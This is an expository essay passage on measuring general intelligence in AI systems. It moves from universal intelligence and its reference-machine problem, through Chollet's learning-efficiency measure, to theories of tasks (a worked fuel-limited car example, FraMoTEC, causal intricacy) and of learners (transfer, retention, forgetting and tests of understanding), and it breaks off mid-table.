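Some evidence supports a preference for simplicity. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) note that real datasets compress well, whereas almost all data drawn from a uniform distribution hardly compress at all. They also find that neural networks favour simple patterns. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) accepts this but asks "low complexity relative to what, and why". It adds that arguing from past success already assumes that what has worked will keep working.

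The theorems imply that any measure of general ability needs an assumption about which environments matter, but they do not rule out such a measure. In universal intelligence, much of that assumption comes from the choice of reference machine.

### How much the reference machine can change

Hutter later helped show that the dependence is worse than he and Legg had hoped. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised. AIXI considers every computable environment, updates the probability of each as evidence comes in, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. If AIXI uses the same reference machine as the measure, no agent has a higher universal intelligence.

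With a different machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum. One can construct an environment that gives no reward if an agent starts with the action AIXI takes first, and the full reward if it starts with any other. If this environment gets 99% of the weight and all environments share the remaining 1% in the old proportions, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. The new weights still satisfy the formal requirements, because every computable environment has some weight.

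Leike and Hutter also prove that any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes with a suitable choice of machine. Such a machine puts most of the weight on an environment that acts normally while the agent keeps to that behaviour and gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

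AIXI may never correct a bad starting assumption, because an agent observes only the consequences of its own actions. If it starts with the assumption that departing from a routine will end all future reward, it never departs, and so never gets evidence that the assumption is false. A program that only predicts a sequence can correct a bad starting assumption because it receives the right answer after every guess, and changing its reference machine adds only a limited number of errors.

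Leike and Hutter call the machines in these proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They discuss Markus Müller's attempt to rate machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the probability distribution he needed does not exist. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short interpreter on some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Requiring a short interpreter gives little protection anyway. One of the bad machines makes AIXI keep to a routine whenever it expects the routine to earn more than 0.01, and that machine can run the original machine's programs with only seven extra bits.

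### Approximations that a computer can run

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment and the sum has infinitely many terms. Legg and Veness estimate it by sampling and call the estimate the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

Their reference machine runs a modified version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols. They generate programs at random, which produces short programs more often, so these need no extra weighting. Each program is an environment that reads the agent's actions and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. They discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond, since there is no general way to tell whether it would ever finish. They reverse the rewards in half the programs so that an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

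Legg and Veness tested most of their agents on 10,000 sampled programs at each setting. With 100,000 turns in each environment, the agents ranked as expected. Random action scored lowest, followed by an agent that ignored its observations, three versions of a standard reinforcement learning method called Q-learning, and finally MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. With fewer turns, scores fell and MC-AIXI lost its advantage because it learned slowly, so the ranking depended partly on how long the agents had to learn.

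As in the original definition, the agents may learn during each trial and the environments may respond to them. Legg and Veness fixed the machine, the length of the trials and the limit on computation. When they changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape and the order of its outputs, the results stayed qualitatively the same. This is mild evidence that an ordinary machine need not behave like Leike and Hutter's rigged ones. But these were small variations on one machine, and a ranking that matches the researchers' expectations does not show that the test would rank unfamiliar systems correctly.

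*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) describes a test that uses a language model as the reference machine. A program is then a written instruction, and its length in bits depends on how improbable its wording is under the model. Test-takers must continue a sequence such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". A short program for this sequence is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The test measures complexity as the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. This measure, due to Leonid Levin, is computable in principle, but in practice Hernández-Orallo has to search for short instructions and may miss the shortest.

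Twelve language models did worse as complexity rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Because the reference model is frozen, the scale stays fixed when better systems appear, and the method can estimate an item's difficulty before any system has solved it. The method still depends on a choice of machine, but that choice is explicit and favours what is simple to describe in human language. The drawback is that the sequences do not react to the answers. Legg and Hutter had criticised Hernández-Orallo's original 1998 test of this kind for leaving out interaction with an environment.

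### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

An agent's universal intelligence score is based on the rewards it earns, regardless of how it earns them. Legg and Hutter say they would not mind if a successful agent turned out to be a gigantic table of stored answers.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that this misses what intelligence is. With unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, developers can "buy" as much skill at a task as they like. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, but a program's skill may come from its programmers, as much of Deep Blue's did. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, and his definition has four main parts:

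- Scope is the set of tasks over which the evaluator measures the system.
- Priors are what the system already knows about a task before it starts to learn it.
- Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. A repeated example that teaches it nothing does not count.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution goes beyond what the training examples reveal. It is low if the simplest program that fits the examples also handles the new cases.

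Leaving out several details, a system that reaches a given level of skill at a task earns

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the measure averages this over the tasks in the scope, with more weight on skills that the evaluator values more. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.6. One started with priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.3, so it earns 1.5. The other had priors of 0.5 and needed 0.7, so it earns 0.5. An ordinary test would give them the same score.

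The evaluator sets the scope and the required level of skill. During training, the system learns and produces a program for the task. The program must then perform without further help from the system. It may keep a memory during evaluation, and the task may respond to the program's actions. The measure mostly excludes learning after training, so it is less suited than universal intelligence to a learner that never stops adapting.

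Chollet defines priors, experience and generalisation difficulty using algorithmic complexity, so nobody can compute them exactly, and they too depend on a reference machine. The definition also leaves the evaluator to choose the scope and the value of each skill. Chollet is mainly interested in human-like intelligence, which suggests a scope but doesn't specify the tasks in it. The example used invented numbers, but to apply the definition to a real language model, an evaluator would have to estimate how much the training data had already revealed about each task.

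Chollet built the ARC puzzles as a practical test in the spirit of the definition, but Hernández-Orallo observes that the formal measure "plays no operative role" in them. People designed most of the puzzles by hand and judged their difficulty by human performance.

### Whether an ideal helps if nobody can compute it

Legg and Hutter defend their definition by comparing it with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing those tests, somebody could construct a sequence that passed them all and still followed a simple pattern. Legg and Hutter think it is better to keep the strong definition and look for better tests.

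Genewein and colleagues still defend the measure as a guide to what happens as evaluators test systems on larger and larger classes of tasks, rather than as a literal score. A specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a narrow benchmark, but AIXI must eventually outperform it as the range of tasks approaches the full set, provided both have had the same training data.

The comparison with randomness is a good answer to the complaint that universal intelligence is uncomputable, but a weaker one to the problem of the reference machine. Whether an infinite sequence is random in the mathematical sense does not depend on the choice of universal machine, so different tests for randomness all test for the same property. But two approximations of universal intelligence that use different machines can rank two agents differently even if both are perfectly accurate, as happened with Hasty and Patient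 on machines A and B.

Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training on it. Legg and Veness suggest choosing a machine that weights each environment by how likely a system is to meet it in the real world. Building such a machine would require knowing which tasks occur in the real world, how often they occur, and how they differ. How tasks differ is the subject of a theory of tasks, which averaging over all environments had seemed to make unnecessary.

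## What a theory of tasks would contain

Nobody has yet finished a theory of tasks that would let us compare systems that took different tests. Researchers at Reykjavik University have produced a list of what such a theory should do, a notation for describing tasks, simulation software and a proposed measure of how complicated a task is. Thórisson and colleagues also hope that teachers could use the theory to build simpler versions of a task for a student system, and that designers could use it to estimate how much time and energy a machine will need.

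### Leaving the controller out and the body in

The theory would describe task-environments without describing how controllers work. Thórisson and colleagues argue that including facts about the learner in the description of a task would lead testers to keep confusing the two. They add that researchers disagree about which components a system needs to count as intelligent, but can already measure many features of tasks and environments.

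The body stays in the description because it limits what any controller could do. Belenchia illustrates this with the dishwashing example in *Towards a Theory of Causally Grounded Tasks*, a master's thesis from the same group. A controller that can see the plates has a different task from one that can only feel them, and moving two robotic arms is a different task from steering a swarm of thousands of tiny robots. Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues add in *FraMoTEC* that including the body in the environment lets a tester work out what is physically feasible without knowing anything about the controller's mind.

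Two robots with different bodies therefore have different tasks, even in the same kitchen. A tester could compare their controllers by running both in the same simulated body.

Some testers of language models draw the line between agent and environment elsewhere. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) compares agents while holding fixed the description of the environment, the meaning of each action, the format of observations and the rules for ending a session. A change to any of these creates a new version of the environment. The agent's shell, its files and the program that sends its actions count as part of the agent, though a task theorist would probably assign some of them to the body. Either convention can work if everyone uses it. If two laboratories use different conventions, the same better tool counts as an improvement to the system in one and as an easier test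 in the other.

### What the theory should make possible

Thórisson and colleagues list six things that a theory of tasks should let people do:

1. Compare tasks, whether or not they are similar.
2. Describe a task more abstractly or more concretely, for instance by going from "wash this blue plate" to "remove dirt from a surface" and back.
3. Estimate what a task will cost in time, energy, errors and other resources, and what it will yield.
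4. Characterise a task by measurable quantities, such as how much the system can observe, how long it waits for feedback and what instructions it receives.
5. Split a task into subtasks, down to the smallest elements.
6. Build new tasks by combining old ones, varying them or working from a specification.

The random programs that Legg and Veness used as environments go some way towards the sixth, because a computer can generate as many as a tester wants. But people can hardly tell from the code how two of these environments differ. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, in *Towards Flexible Task Environments for Comprehensive Evaluation of Artificial Intelligent Systems*, made this complaint in 2015 and named eleven properties that a better framework should support:

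| Property | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Determinism | Whether the same action in the same state always has the same result |
| Ergodicity | How far the system can undo its mistakes and try again |
| Continuity | Whether quantities vary smoothly or in steps, and how fine the steps are |
| Asynchronicity | Whether events can happen at any time or only in turns |
| Dynamism | How much the environment changes when the system does nothing |
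| Observability | How much the sensors reveal, how precisely and how often |
| Controllability | How much the actuators can change, how precisely and how quickly |
| Parallel causal chains | Whether several processes or goals run at once and affect each other |
| Number of agents | Whether others, such as teachers or rivals, act in the environment too |
| Periodicity | Whether events or structures recur, like day and night |
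| Repeatability | Whether a tester can run exactly the same course of events again |

A task-environment can be both random and repeatable if the tester stores the random numbers and reuses them. Crossed tests of old and new learners depend on this. A tester can vary the other properties one at a time, for instance by having someone else move the plates while the robot works.

### The notation

Thórisson and colleagues start from a world,

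W = ⟨V, F, S₀, D, R⟩.

V contains the variables, which are all the things that can change or hold a value, such as a plate's position. F contains the dynamics, the rules that turn each state into the next. S₀ is the initial state, D gives the values each variable may take, and R contains relations that hold in every state, for instance that two plates never occupy the same space. An environment is a part of this world containing only the variables and rules that matter for some purpose.

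A complete state gives a value to every variable. People rarely know or care about all of them, so they use partial states, which give a range for some variables and leave out the rest. For example, "the plate is within a centimetre of its slot in the rack" is a partial state, and many complete states fit it.

The body, B = ⟨V_S, V_A⟩, is made up of the variables the controller can read (V_S) and those it can set (V_A). A problem consists of an initial state, goal states and failure states. A solution is a sequence of actions that reaches all the goal states and none of the failure states. A problem becomes a task when somebody assigns it to an agent, and the way they convey it is part of the task.

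Some goals seem to require reaching a state, and others maintaining one. The same notation covers both, because any goal state has to last long enough for somebody to detect it. Belenchia's later version of the definition adds subgoals, constraints, and permitted start and stop times.

### A car with ten joules of fuel

Thórisson and colleagues give the example of a car on a frictionless surface. The car has a mass of 2 kilograms, starts at rest at a position of 2 metres and carries 10 joules of fuel. The controller can read the car's position and set the power from 0 to 10 joules a second. The goal is a partial state in which the car's position is above 10 metres, the time is below 5 seconds and some fuel remains.

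All the fuel that the car burns turns into kinetic energy, ½mv². Since m is 2, v² equals the number of joules burned so far. At constant power P, the speed after t seconds is therefore √(Pt) and the distance covered is ⅔√P · t^(3/2). The target is 8 metres away, so the car reaches it after

t = (144/P)^(1/3) seconds,

provided that the fuel lasts.

Thórisson and colleagues describe two ways of driving. At 0.15 joules a second, the formula gives 9.865 seconds, and the car has 8.52 joules left. At full power, the tank is empty after 1 second. The car has then covered 2.11 metres and is moving at 3.16 metres a second, so it coasts the other 5.89 metres in 1.863 seconds and arrives after 2.863. Both times agree with the published ones, but neither run achieves the stated goal. The slow car misses the deadline by almost five seconds, and the fast one arrives with an empty tank when it should have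 some fuel left. (The published rules would also let the car go on accelerating without fuel. The figure of 2.863 seconds assumes that it coasts.)

Constant power does achieve the goal if it lies between about 1.15 and 2.63 joules a second. But it is more economical to burn the fuel at the start and then coast. The car's speed depends only on how much fuel it has burned so far, so burning the same amount earlier gets it there sooner. If it burns E joules at full power and then coasts, it arrives after

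T = E/30 + 8/√E seconds,

and no controller can do better with the same fuel.

| Way of driving | Arrival | Fuel left | Goal achieved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full power until the tank is empty | 2.863 s | 0 J | No |
| Constant 0.15 J/s | 9.865 s | 8.52 J | No |
| Constant 2 J/s | 4.16 s | 1.68 J | Yes |
| Full power for 0.4 s, then coasting | 4.13 s | 6 J | Yes |

An ordinary test would pass the last two drivers. A tester who knows the formula can also see that the driver who used a constant 2 joules a second burned about twice as much fuel as necessary, and that nobody could meet the deadline with less than about 2.65 joules.

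Thórisson and colleagues also suggest comparing the number of solutions with the number of possible action sequences, which gives the chance that a random performer succeeds. A driver that picks a power setting at random and keeps to it achieves the goal about 15% of the time. If it has to do this twice in a row, starting afresh each time, it succeeds about 2% of the time.

### Adding friction or a delayed sensor

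Small changes to a task's description produce a family of related tasks. Suppose the surface has a little friction. On level ground the friction force is μmg, where μ is the coefficient of friction, m is the car's mass and g is 9.81 m/s². If μ is 0.05, the force is about 0.98 newtons, and overcoming it for 8 metres takes 7.85 of the car's 10 joules.

The driver at a constant 2 joules a second now fails. After 5 seconds the car has only reached position 8.95 and its tank is empty. No other constant setting works either, so the random driver's chance of success drops from 15% to zero. The task can still be solved, because a car that burns 9.5 joules at full power and then coasts arrives after about 4 seconds. Once μ exceeds about 0.064, friction would use up all 10 joules and no controller could succeed.

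A tester who has a description of both tasks can calculate that the same driver would pass the first and fail the second, so she can attribute the failure to the friction rather than to the driver.

Whether a delayed sensor matters depends on the goal. If the car only has to pass position 10, a position reading that is half a second old won't affect a driver that follows a fixed plan. The delay is a problem if the car has brakes and must stop there, because at 3 metres a second it is already 1.5 metres beyond the position its sensor shows.

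Thórisson and colleagues proposed a description language in 2015 that lets a tester make such changes by editing a line or two. In their sample task, an agent moves across a plane to a goal. To delay the agent's knowledge of its own position by one time step, the tester replaces ax(t) with ax(t−dt) in the list of observations and does the same for the other coordinate. Replacing the goal's fixed horizontal position with 4 + 3 sin(t) makes the goal move back and forth.

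### FraMoTEC

FraMoTEC, Python software by Thorarensen and colleagues, implements part of this programme. A tester builds a task-environment from objects, rules for how they change, motors, sensors and goals, and can group these into larger reusable blocks. She can turn a car race into a parking task by requiring the car to end up between two points.

Thorarensen and colleagues tried it with a simple reinforcement learner. In one task, the learner had to move an object to a target within 60 seconds, using at most 5,000 joules. In another, it also had to switch on a plotter at the right position, and the object could not move while the plotter was on. The learner practised on versions of each task in which the object started closer to the target, then attempted the real task 200 times while still learning. FraMoTEC plots the time and energy of each successful attempt against the least energy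 any controller would need to finish in that time, as in the formula for the car.

The researchers wrote a controller specifically for the plotter task, and it did much better than the learner but never improved. They designed it to win, so the comparison mainly shows how the tool can display skill and learning separately.

In another trial, a fixed controller had to bring 10 objects to their targets, and then 20. The larger task took more time and energy, but less than twice as much. Thorarensen and colleagues conclude that the controller seems to scale well, but concede that the result may partly reflect how they built the environment. To separate these explanations, they would need to know how the minimum time and energy grow when a task gains a dimension, which they leave to future work. The group later built a more general simulator called SAGE.

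### Causal diagrams and intricacy

A simulation shows what happens in a task but may not make clear which parts matter. Belenchia therefore describes tasks with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The diagrams mark which variables the controller can set, which it can read and which make up the goal. For the car, arrows would run from power to speed, from speed to position and from position to the sensor reading. If fog affects the sensor, another arrow runs from fog to the reading. Because the reading and the position are separate variables, a tester can make the sensor worse without altering how the car moves.

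Belenchia treats the level of detail in a task's description as part of the task. Producing a certain output from an electronic circuit is one task when described in terms of logic gates and another when described in terms of chemical reactions. An agent's body limits how detailed a useful description can be. Human eyes and hands cannot pick out single atoms, so an atom-by-atom description of the dishes is no use to a person.

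*About the Intricacy of Tasks* uses these diagrams to measure how complicated a task is, regardless of who attempts it. Eberding, Belenchia and colleagues (2022) call this quantity intricacy and give it three parts. The one with the most weight is the smallest number of cause-and-effect models that a system needs in order to reach the goal. The others are the number, length and mathematical form of the causal chains, and the number of hidden variables that interfere with them. They compare four versions of a task in which an agent must move to a certain position:

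| Version | Models needed | Mechanisms | Hidden influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 2 | 2, linear | 0 |
| Grid with visible walls | 4 | 4, linear and non-linear | 0 |
| Grid with invisible walls | 4 | 4, linear and non-linear | 2 |
| Continuous space, where the agent turns and drives | 5 | 5, linear and non-linear | 0 |

Eberding and colleagues rank the continuous version as the most intricate because it needs the most models. They did not test this ranking on learners, and a learner might well have more trouble with the invisible walls. They also still lack an automatic way to calculate intricacy for larger tasks.

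The result also depends on how detailed the description is, since a finer description contains more causes and effects. Universal intelligence has a similar problem, because its scores depend on the choice of reference machine, although here the limits of the body leave less room for choice.

Eberding and colleagues also state that higher intricacy means fewer solutions. The car is a counterexample. If the deadline moves from 5 seconds to 3, no constant power setting succeeds any more, though a driver that burns 9 joules at full power still arrives in 2.97 seconds. Every cause and effect stays the same, so intricacy does too, and a tester would have to report the share of solutions separately.

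### Whether difficulty belongs to the task

One objection to a theory of tasks is that no task is difficult in itself. Belenchia imagines a lamp that lights up when three switches are in the right positions. Finding those positions takes at most eight tries. Adding another 997 switches with no connection to the lamp doesn't change the task's intricacy, and a controller that knows the three switches can ignore the rest. The task is harder for a newcomer, who has to find out which switches matter.

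Belenchia accepts the point and defines difficulty as a relation between a task and a controller. Effective intricacy is what remains of a task's intricacy after subtracting everything the controller already knows, so it falls as the controller learns. Eberding and colleagues add the available resources R and the noise N in sensors and actuators, and write difficulty as

D = C × I × R × N,

where C is the controller and I the intricacy. This is a list of what difficulty depends on rather than a formula that anyone can calculate, because they do not explain how to express a controller as a number. To work out effective intricacy, an evaluator would also have to know what the learner already knows, which may be the very thing she wants to find out.

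A change to a task can make it harder for one system and easier for another. Rodionov had language-model agents solve mazes, either directly or after seven tutorial mazes. The tutorials lowered the scores of GPT-5.5 agents at both reasoning-effort settings. They raised the scores of GPT-5.6-sol agents at its lower setting and had small, mixed effects at its higher one. Which version of the test is harder therefore depends on the model taking it.

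This makes it doubtful that we can compare two systems just by working out how their tasks are related. If one learner masters the car with friction and another masters parking with a delayed sensor, we can't tell from the physics alone which achieved more. But some facts about a task hold for every controller, such as the 2.65 joules that the car needs to meet its deadline. A tester can also use the description to vary one property at a time, and find out the difficulty by measuring how each learner responds. Other researchers try to make difficulty comparable across systems by rating tasks according to the abilities they require.

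### Language and social tasks

Thórisson and colleagues base their theory on physics because physical quantities are measurable, and because everything worthwhile that AI systems do eventually results in physical events. A letter asking a landlord to repair the heating also has physical results, but that doesn't help much in evaluating how well it is written. A polite letter and an insulting one can take the same number of keystrokes and as much energy, though perhaps only the polite one will get the repair done.

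However, the notation also works with non-physical variables. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning environments, describes an environment by its possible states, the available actions and the probabilities of moving between states. The states can be dialogues or web pages, with language taking the place of physics. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines a task even more abstractly, as an interactive environment and a performance measure, and agents attempt the task within a resource budget.

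The goal is often harder to specify than the environment. *ClawGym II* (2026) defines a task for a computer-using agent as an instruction and a starting workspace, which contains files, running programs and other resources. Testers commonly decide whether the agent has succeeded by having a stronger model judge its work against a list of criteria. The goal is then whatever the judge accepts, so replacing the judge changes the task, even if the instruction and workspace stay the same.

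Researchers can already build some social tasks to order. *EnactToM* (2026) is a benchmark for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know and believe. People choose whether a task is purely cooperative or mixed and set the depth of reasoning from 1 to 3. A program then writes the goal in a formal planning language and uses it to derive the story and the secret information each participant receives. The program can submit the task only after it passes a review and a trial run. This partly meets the sixth requirement without any physics, though the depth setting is useful only if tasks with higher settings require deeper reasoning.

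*The Task Space* comes closer to meeting the first requirement, the comparison of tasks. This framework for research on human teams describes tasks by a common set of features. Models that use these features predict the advantage of working in a group on tasks not used to train them, and they do so significantly better than traditional classifications of tasks. On creative tasks, for example, the advantage depends on whether people can verify the answers objectively. These relations come from human teams, so researchers would have to test whether they hold for AI systems.

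These examples weaken the objection that a theory of tasks must leave out language and social life. But such tasks are harder to analyze than the car, mainly because the car's dynamics fit into a few lines and anyone can calculate what friction will do. Belenchia's diagrams also require a designer who knows every variable and mechanism in the task. In a negotiation, the dynamics include the other party, who may be learning too, and no designer can specify in advance how they will respond.

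## What a theory of learners would contain

A complete description of a task still leaves out what a system brings to it and how that changes with experience. Two robots may wash the same dishes equally well today, although one has stopped improving and the other will be twice as fast next month. Bieger and colleagues objected to testing at a single moment because it misses this difference. A theory of learners would define the ways a system can change so that evaluators could measure them in any learner. Ideally, it would also predict these changes from the system's design.

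### Performance and knowledge

Bieger and colleagues write the performance of a system as

P(X, A, K),

where X is the task-environment, A the system and K its knowledge. Knowledge here includes beliefs, skills and priorities, so K covers everything in the controller that experience can change, while A covers what stays constant. An ordinary test gives one value of P, for whatever the system happened to know that day.

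A system that starts with knowledge K₀ and trains on X from time t₀ to tₙ ends up with knowledge K(X, A, K₀, t₀:tₙ). Putting this into P and varying tₙ gives a learning curve, whose slope is the learning rate. Evaluators can also report how long the system takes to reach a given score, such as 90%. Bieger and colleagues also want to know how much new information the system needs, since some algorithms go over the same data repeatedly. Chollet's measure of efficiency likewise counts experience rather than hours.

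Rising scores may not show learning, because a system that makes more attempts has more chances to get lucky. *EdgeBench* (2026), a study by ByteDance's Seed team, tested for this by giving Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks under two conditions. In one, the model worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the restarts 36.1, so accumulated experience added about 7 points.

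A model may also score well because of what it knew beforehand. To compare learning speeds, *EdgeBench* used 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts were similarly poor, at about 7 points out of 100, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. Matching the first scores is a sensible but imperfect control, since a model may have knowledge that only becomes useful later in the task.

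*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares each system's reward with and without its memory, and calls the difference its gain. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and earns more reward if it needs fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. Across six such tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad achieved 18.2% of the improvement available to it, and GPT-5.4 with a notepad achieved 7.8%. GPT-5.4 had the higher total reward, though the difference was within the margin of error, so ranking the two by reward would not have shown which learned more.

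### Two learners with the same final scores

Transfer and retention concern more than one task. Suppose two office assistants, Builder and Keeper, train for ten hours on processing invoices and then ten hours on travel claims. Testers also train a fresh copy of each assistant on travel claims alone.

| Measurement | Builder | Keeper |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices, after ten hours on invoices | 90% | 60% |
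| Travel claims, before any practice on them | 45% | 5% |
| Travel claims, after ten hours on them | 80% | 80% |
| Invoices, at the end | 60% | 60% |
| Travel claims, fresh copy after ten hours on them | 60% | 90% |
| Hours a fresh copy needs to reach 80% on travel claims | 25 | 6 |

Both assistants finish with 60% on invoices and 80% on travel claims. An exam on the last day would not distinguish them, even with a separate score for each task.

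Bieger and colleagues define several kinds of transfer. Raw transfer is the score on the second task after training only on the first, which is 45% for Builder and 5% for Keeper. Training-time transfer is the time that earlier training saves on the second task. Builder saves 15 hours, because it reaches 80% on travel claims in 10 hours instead of 25, while Keeper loses 4, because it takes 10 hours instead of 6. Composite transfer also counts the time spent on the first task. Builder needs 20 hours in all, still fewer than the 25 it would need for travel claims alone, so a teacher who cared only about travel claims would do better to start with invoices. Keeper would take 14 hours longer that way than if it trained on travel claims alone.

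Retention shows the opposite pattern. Builder lost 30 points on invoices while it learned travel claims, and Keeper lost none. Interference is the harm that learning one task does to later learning or to earlier skills. Learning invoices interfered with Keeper's later learning, and learning travel claims interfered with Builder's earlier skill. If their employer adds payroll and the pattern continues, Builder will learn it quickly but need a refresher on the older jobs, and it would be better to train a fresh copy of Keeper than to teach payroll to the existing one.

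Something similar happens with real systems. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents that share a frozen language model but store past work differently. Each agent was given the same test task repeatedly among 100 other tasks, and only the other tasks could update its memory. In one condition, most of these were programming tasks that the researchers expected to interfere with the test task. On the later tests, HippoRAG-v2, which looks up past interactions, averaged 7.0 points above its starting score, and AutoSkill, which stores reusable skills, averaged 6.7.

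The published averages imply that the two agents ended with similar net gains in different ways. HippoRAG-v2 gained about 17 points from five helpful warm-up tasks, then lost about 10 points. AutoSkill gained only about 7 points from the warm-up but kept nearly all of them.

The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes the usual measure of forgetting, which is the drop from a system's best earlier score on a task to its final one. This drop can be larger than the one between the first and final scores. *LifeMem* (2026) reports the scores of GPT-4o-mini with a memory system as it learned nine sets of tasks in turn. On the first set, household chores in a text-based world, it scored 48.5% at first, 50.7% after the second set, 40.3% after the sixth and 44.8% at the end. Its final score was 3.7 points below its first and about 6 below its best. The early rise may be chance, but testing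 only at the beginning and end would have missed the much larger dip in between.

These measures also depend on the order of the tasks. Yang and colleagues gave four agents the same 50 tasks in two orders, and the agent with the best average in one order had the worst in the other. A description of a learner's transfer or retention therefore has to specify what it learned and in which order.

### Robustness and the distance between tasks

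To measure robustness, a tester plots performance against a disturbance. She can add noise or delay to the sensors, put irrelevant objects in the environment, give the system a second task or disable one of its parts. Bieger and colleagues also want to know how a system fails. A sudden drop to a score of zero could mean that the system is behaving erratically, or that it has sensibly stopped and called for help.

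Generalisation is performance on tasks that differ from the training task. To measure it, a tester trains the system on one task, tests it on many others, and plots each score against that task's distance from the training task. If performance falls slowly as distance grows, the system generalises well. Bieger and colleagues suggest describing each task by a list of numbers and calculating the distance between lists, for instance by adding up the differences. They say the numbers should come from a "yet-to-be-invented task theory".

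The car from the previous section shows why testers need such a theory. Suppose a learner trains on the frictionless car with an instant sensor. It then succeeds 70% of the time when the coefficient of friction is 0.05, and 40% of the time when the sensor has a delay of half a second. If a tester measures friction in hundredths and delay in seconds, the first task is 5 units away and the second is 0.5, so the learner appears to do better on more distant tasks. If she uses the plain coefficient and milliseconds, the distances are 0.05 and 500, and performance falls with distance as expected. The trend reverses only because the units changed, so testers need a way to decide how much friction is equivalent to how much delay.

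Counting what two tasks have in common can also mislead. Sheikhlar, Thórisson and Eberding's *Autonomous Cumulative Transfer Learning* distinguishes several kinds of similarity, including whether tasks share variables, whether the shared variables matter for the goal, how close their values are, and whether the same action has a similar effect. Two versions of a pole-balancing task can match in all of these ways except the effect of actions and still produce strong negative transfer.

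Another option is to count two tasks as close if experience of one helps a learner with the other. Yang and colleagues chose helpful and interfering tasks this way. They showed three language models one task as an example, measured whether it improved the models' answers to another, and took a majority vote. The method worked for their purpose, since a run of five "helpful" tasks improved all eight agents on average.

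However, it risks being circular as a measure of generalisation. If a learner's own transfer determined the distances, any task it did badly on would count as distant, so it could never do badly on a nearby task. Using other models to set the distances avoids this, but the scale then depends on what those models have learned. One of the three voting models was also the model inside all eight agents.

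### Four tests of understanding

Testers cannot try a general system on every task, so Bieger and Thórisson want to find out whether it understands the things these tasks involve. A system that knows why its methods work has some basis for adapting them. They use "understanding" to mean having accurate models of a thing's parts, of the causal and other relations between those parts, and of the thing's relations to other things.

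Bieger and Thórisson, in *Evaluating Understanding*, propose four tests and illustrate them with an electronic circuit that adds three binary digits, with delays on some of its wires:

- Predict. The system works out the outputs from the inputs, or possible inputs from the outputs.
- Achieve goals. It has to turn on one output before a deadline while keeping a certain wire off. It controls two of the inputs and can only observe the third, so it has to plan backwards from the goal and allow for the delays.
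- Explain. The output of an AND gate, which is on only when both inputs are on, has just come on. One input was on all along, so a good explanation picks out the other.
- Recreate. The system builds an OR gate, which is on when at least one input is on, from an AND gate and three NOT gates, which reverse their input.

Bieger and Thórisson recommend using all four tests because a system may pass any one of them without understanding. Correlations are often enough for prediction. Someone with a barometer can predict rain without knowing what causes it, but could not prevent the rain by moving the needle. A system can also achieve a goal by luck or by repeating a memorised routine, recite an explanation, or copy a design. They think a system without understanding is unlikely to pass all four tests.

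This argument is weaker if one shortcut works for several tests. A language model's training data may include a standard adder, its behaviour, an explanation of it and instructions for building it. Passing all four tests would then show little more than passing one. Bieger and Thórisson suggest introducing unfamiliar changes, such as asking a system that can play tennis how it would play in microgravity. A tester could do the same with the circuit by changing the delays or inventing a new kind of gate.

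Failure is also ambiguous, because a system may have an accurate model of the circuit but be unable to explain it, as nearly all AI systems were when Bieger and Thórisson wrote. Language models can easily produce explanations, but a tester still has to find out whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. To measure how a system acquires understanding, Bieger and Thórisson would test it before and after it has had a chance to learn.

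### What counts as the same learner

All these measures compare a system with itself at different times, so evaluators have to decide which changes count as learning (changes to K, in Bieger and colleagues' notation) and which produce a different system (changes to A). Bieger and colleagues admit that the distinction can be unclear.

Researchers on continual learning, which is learning from a sequence of tasks, usually define learning as a change in the network's parameters. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) notes that they typically keep the architecture and the objective fixed and let only the parameters change. Language-model agents need a wider definition. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three kinds of learning, all of which one system can do: learning within a single session, learning through an external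 store such as notes or saved skills, and learning that changes the parameters.

Test-time training makes the question harder because the model's weights change during the test. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained an open language model on its own attempts at a single hard problem. In each of 50 rounds, the model produced 512 solutions, a program scored them, and the researchers adjusted the weights to favour the best ones. They also stored earlier solutions and gave promising ones back to the model as starting points.

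One of their problems was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The fastest human entry took 1,371 microseconds to run. The table gives the running time of the best program the model found under each condition, with the same number of attempts:

| | No reuse of earlier solutions | Reuse of earlier solutions |
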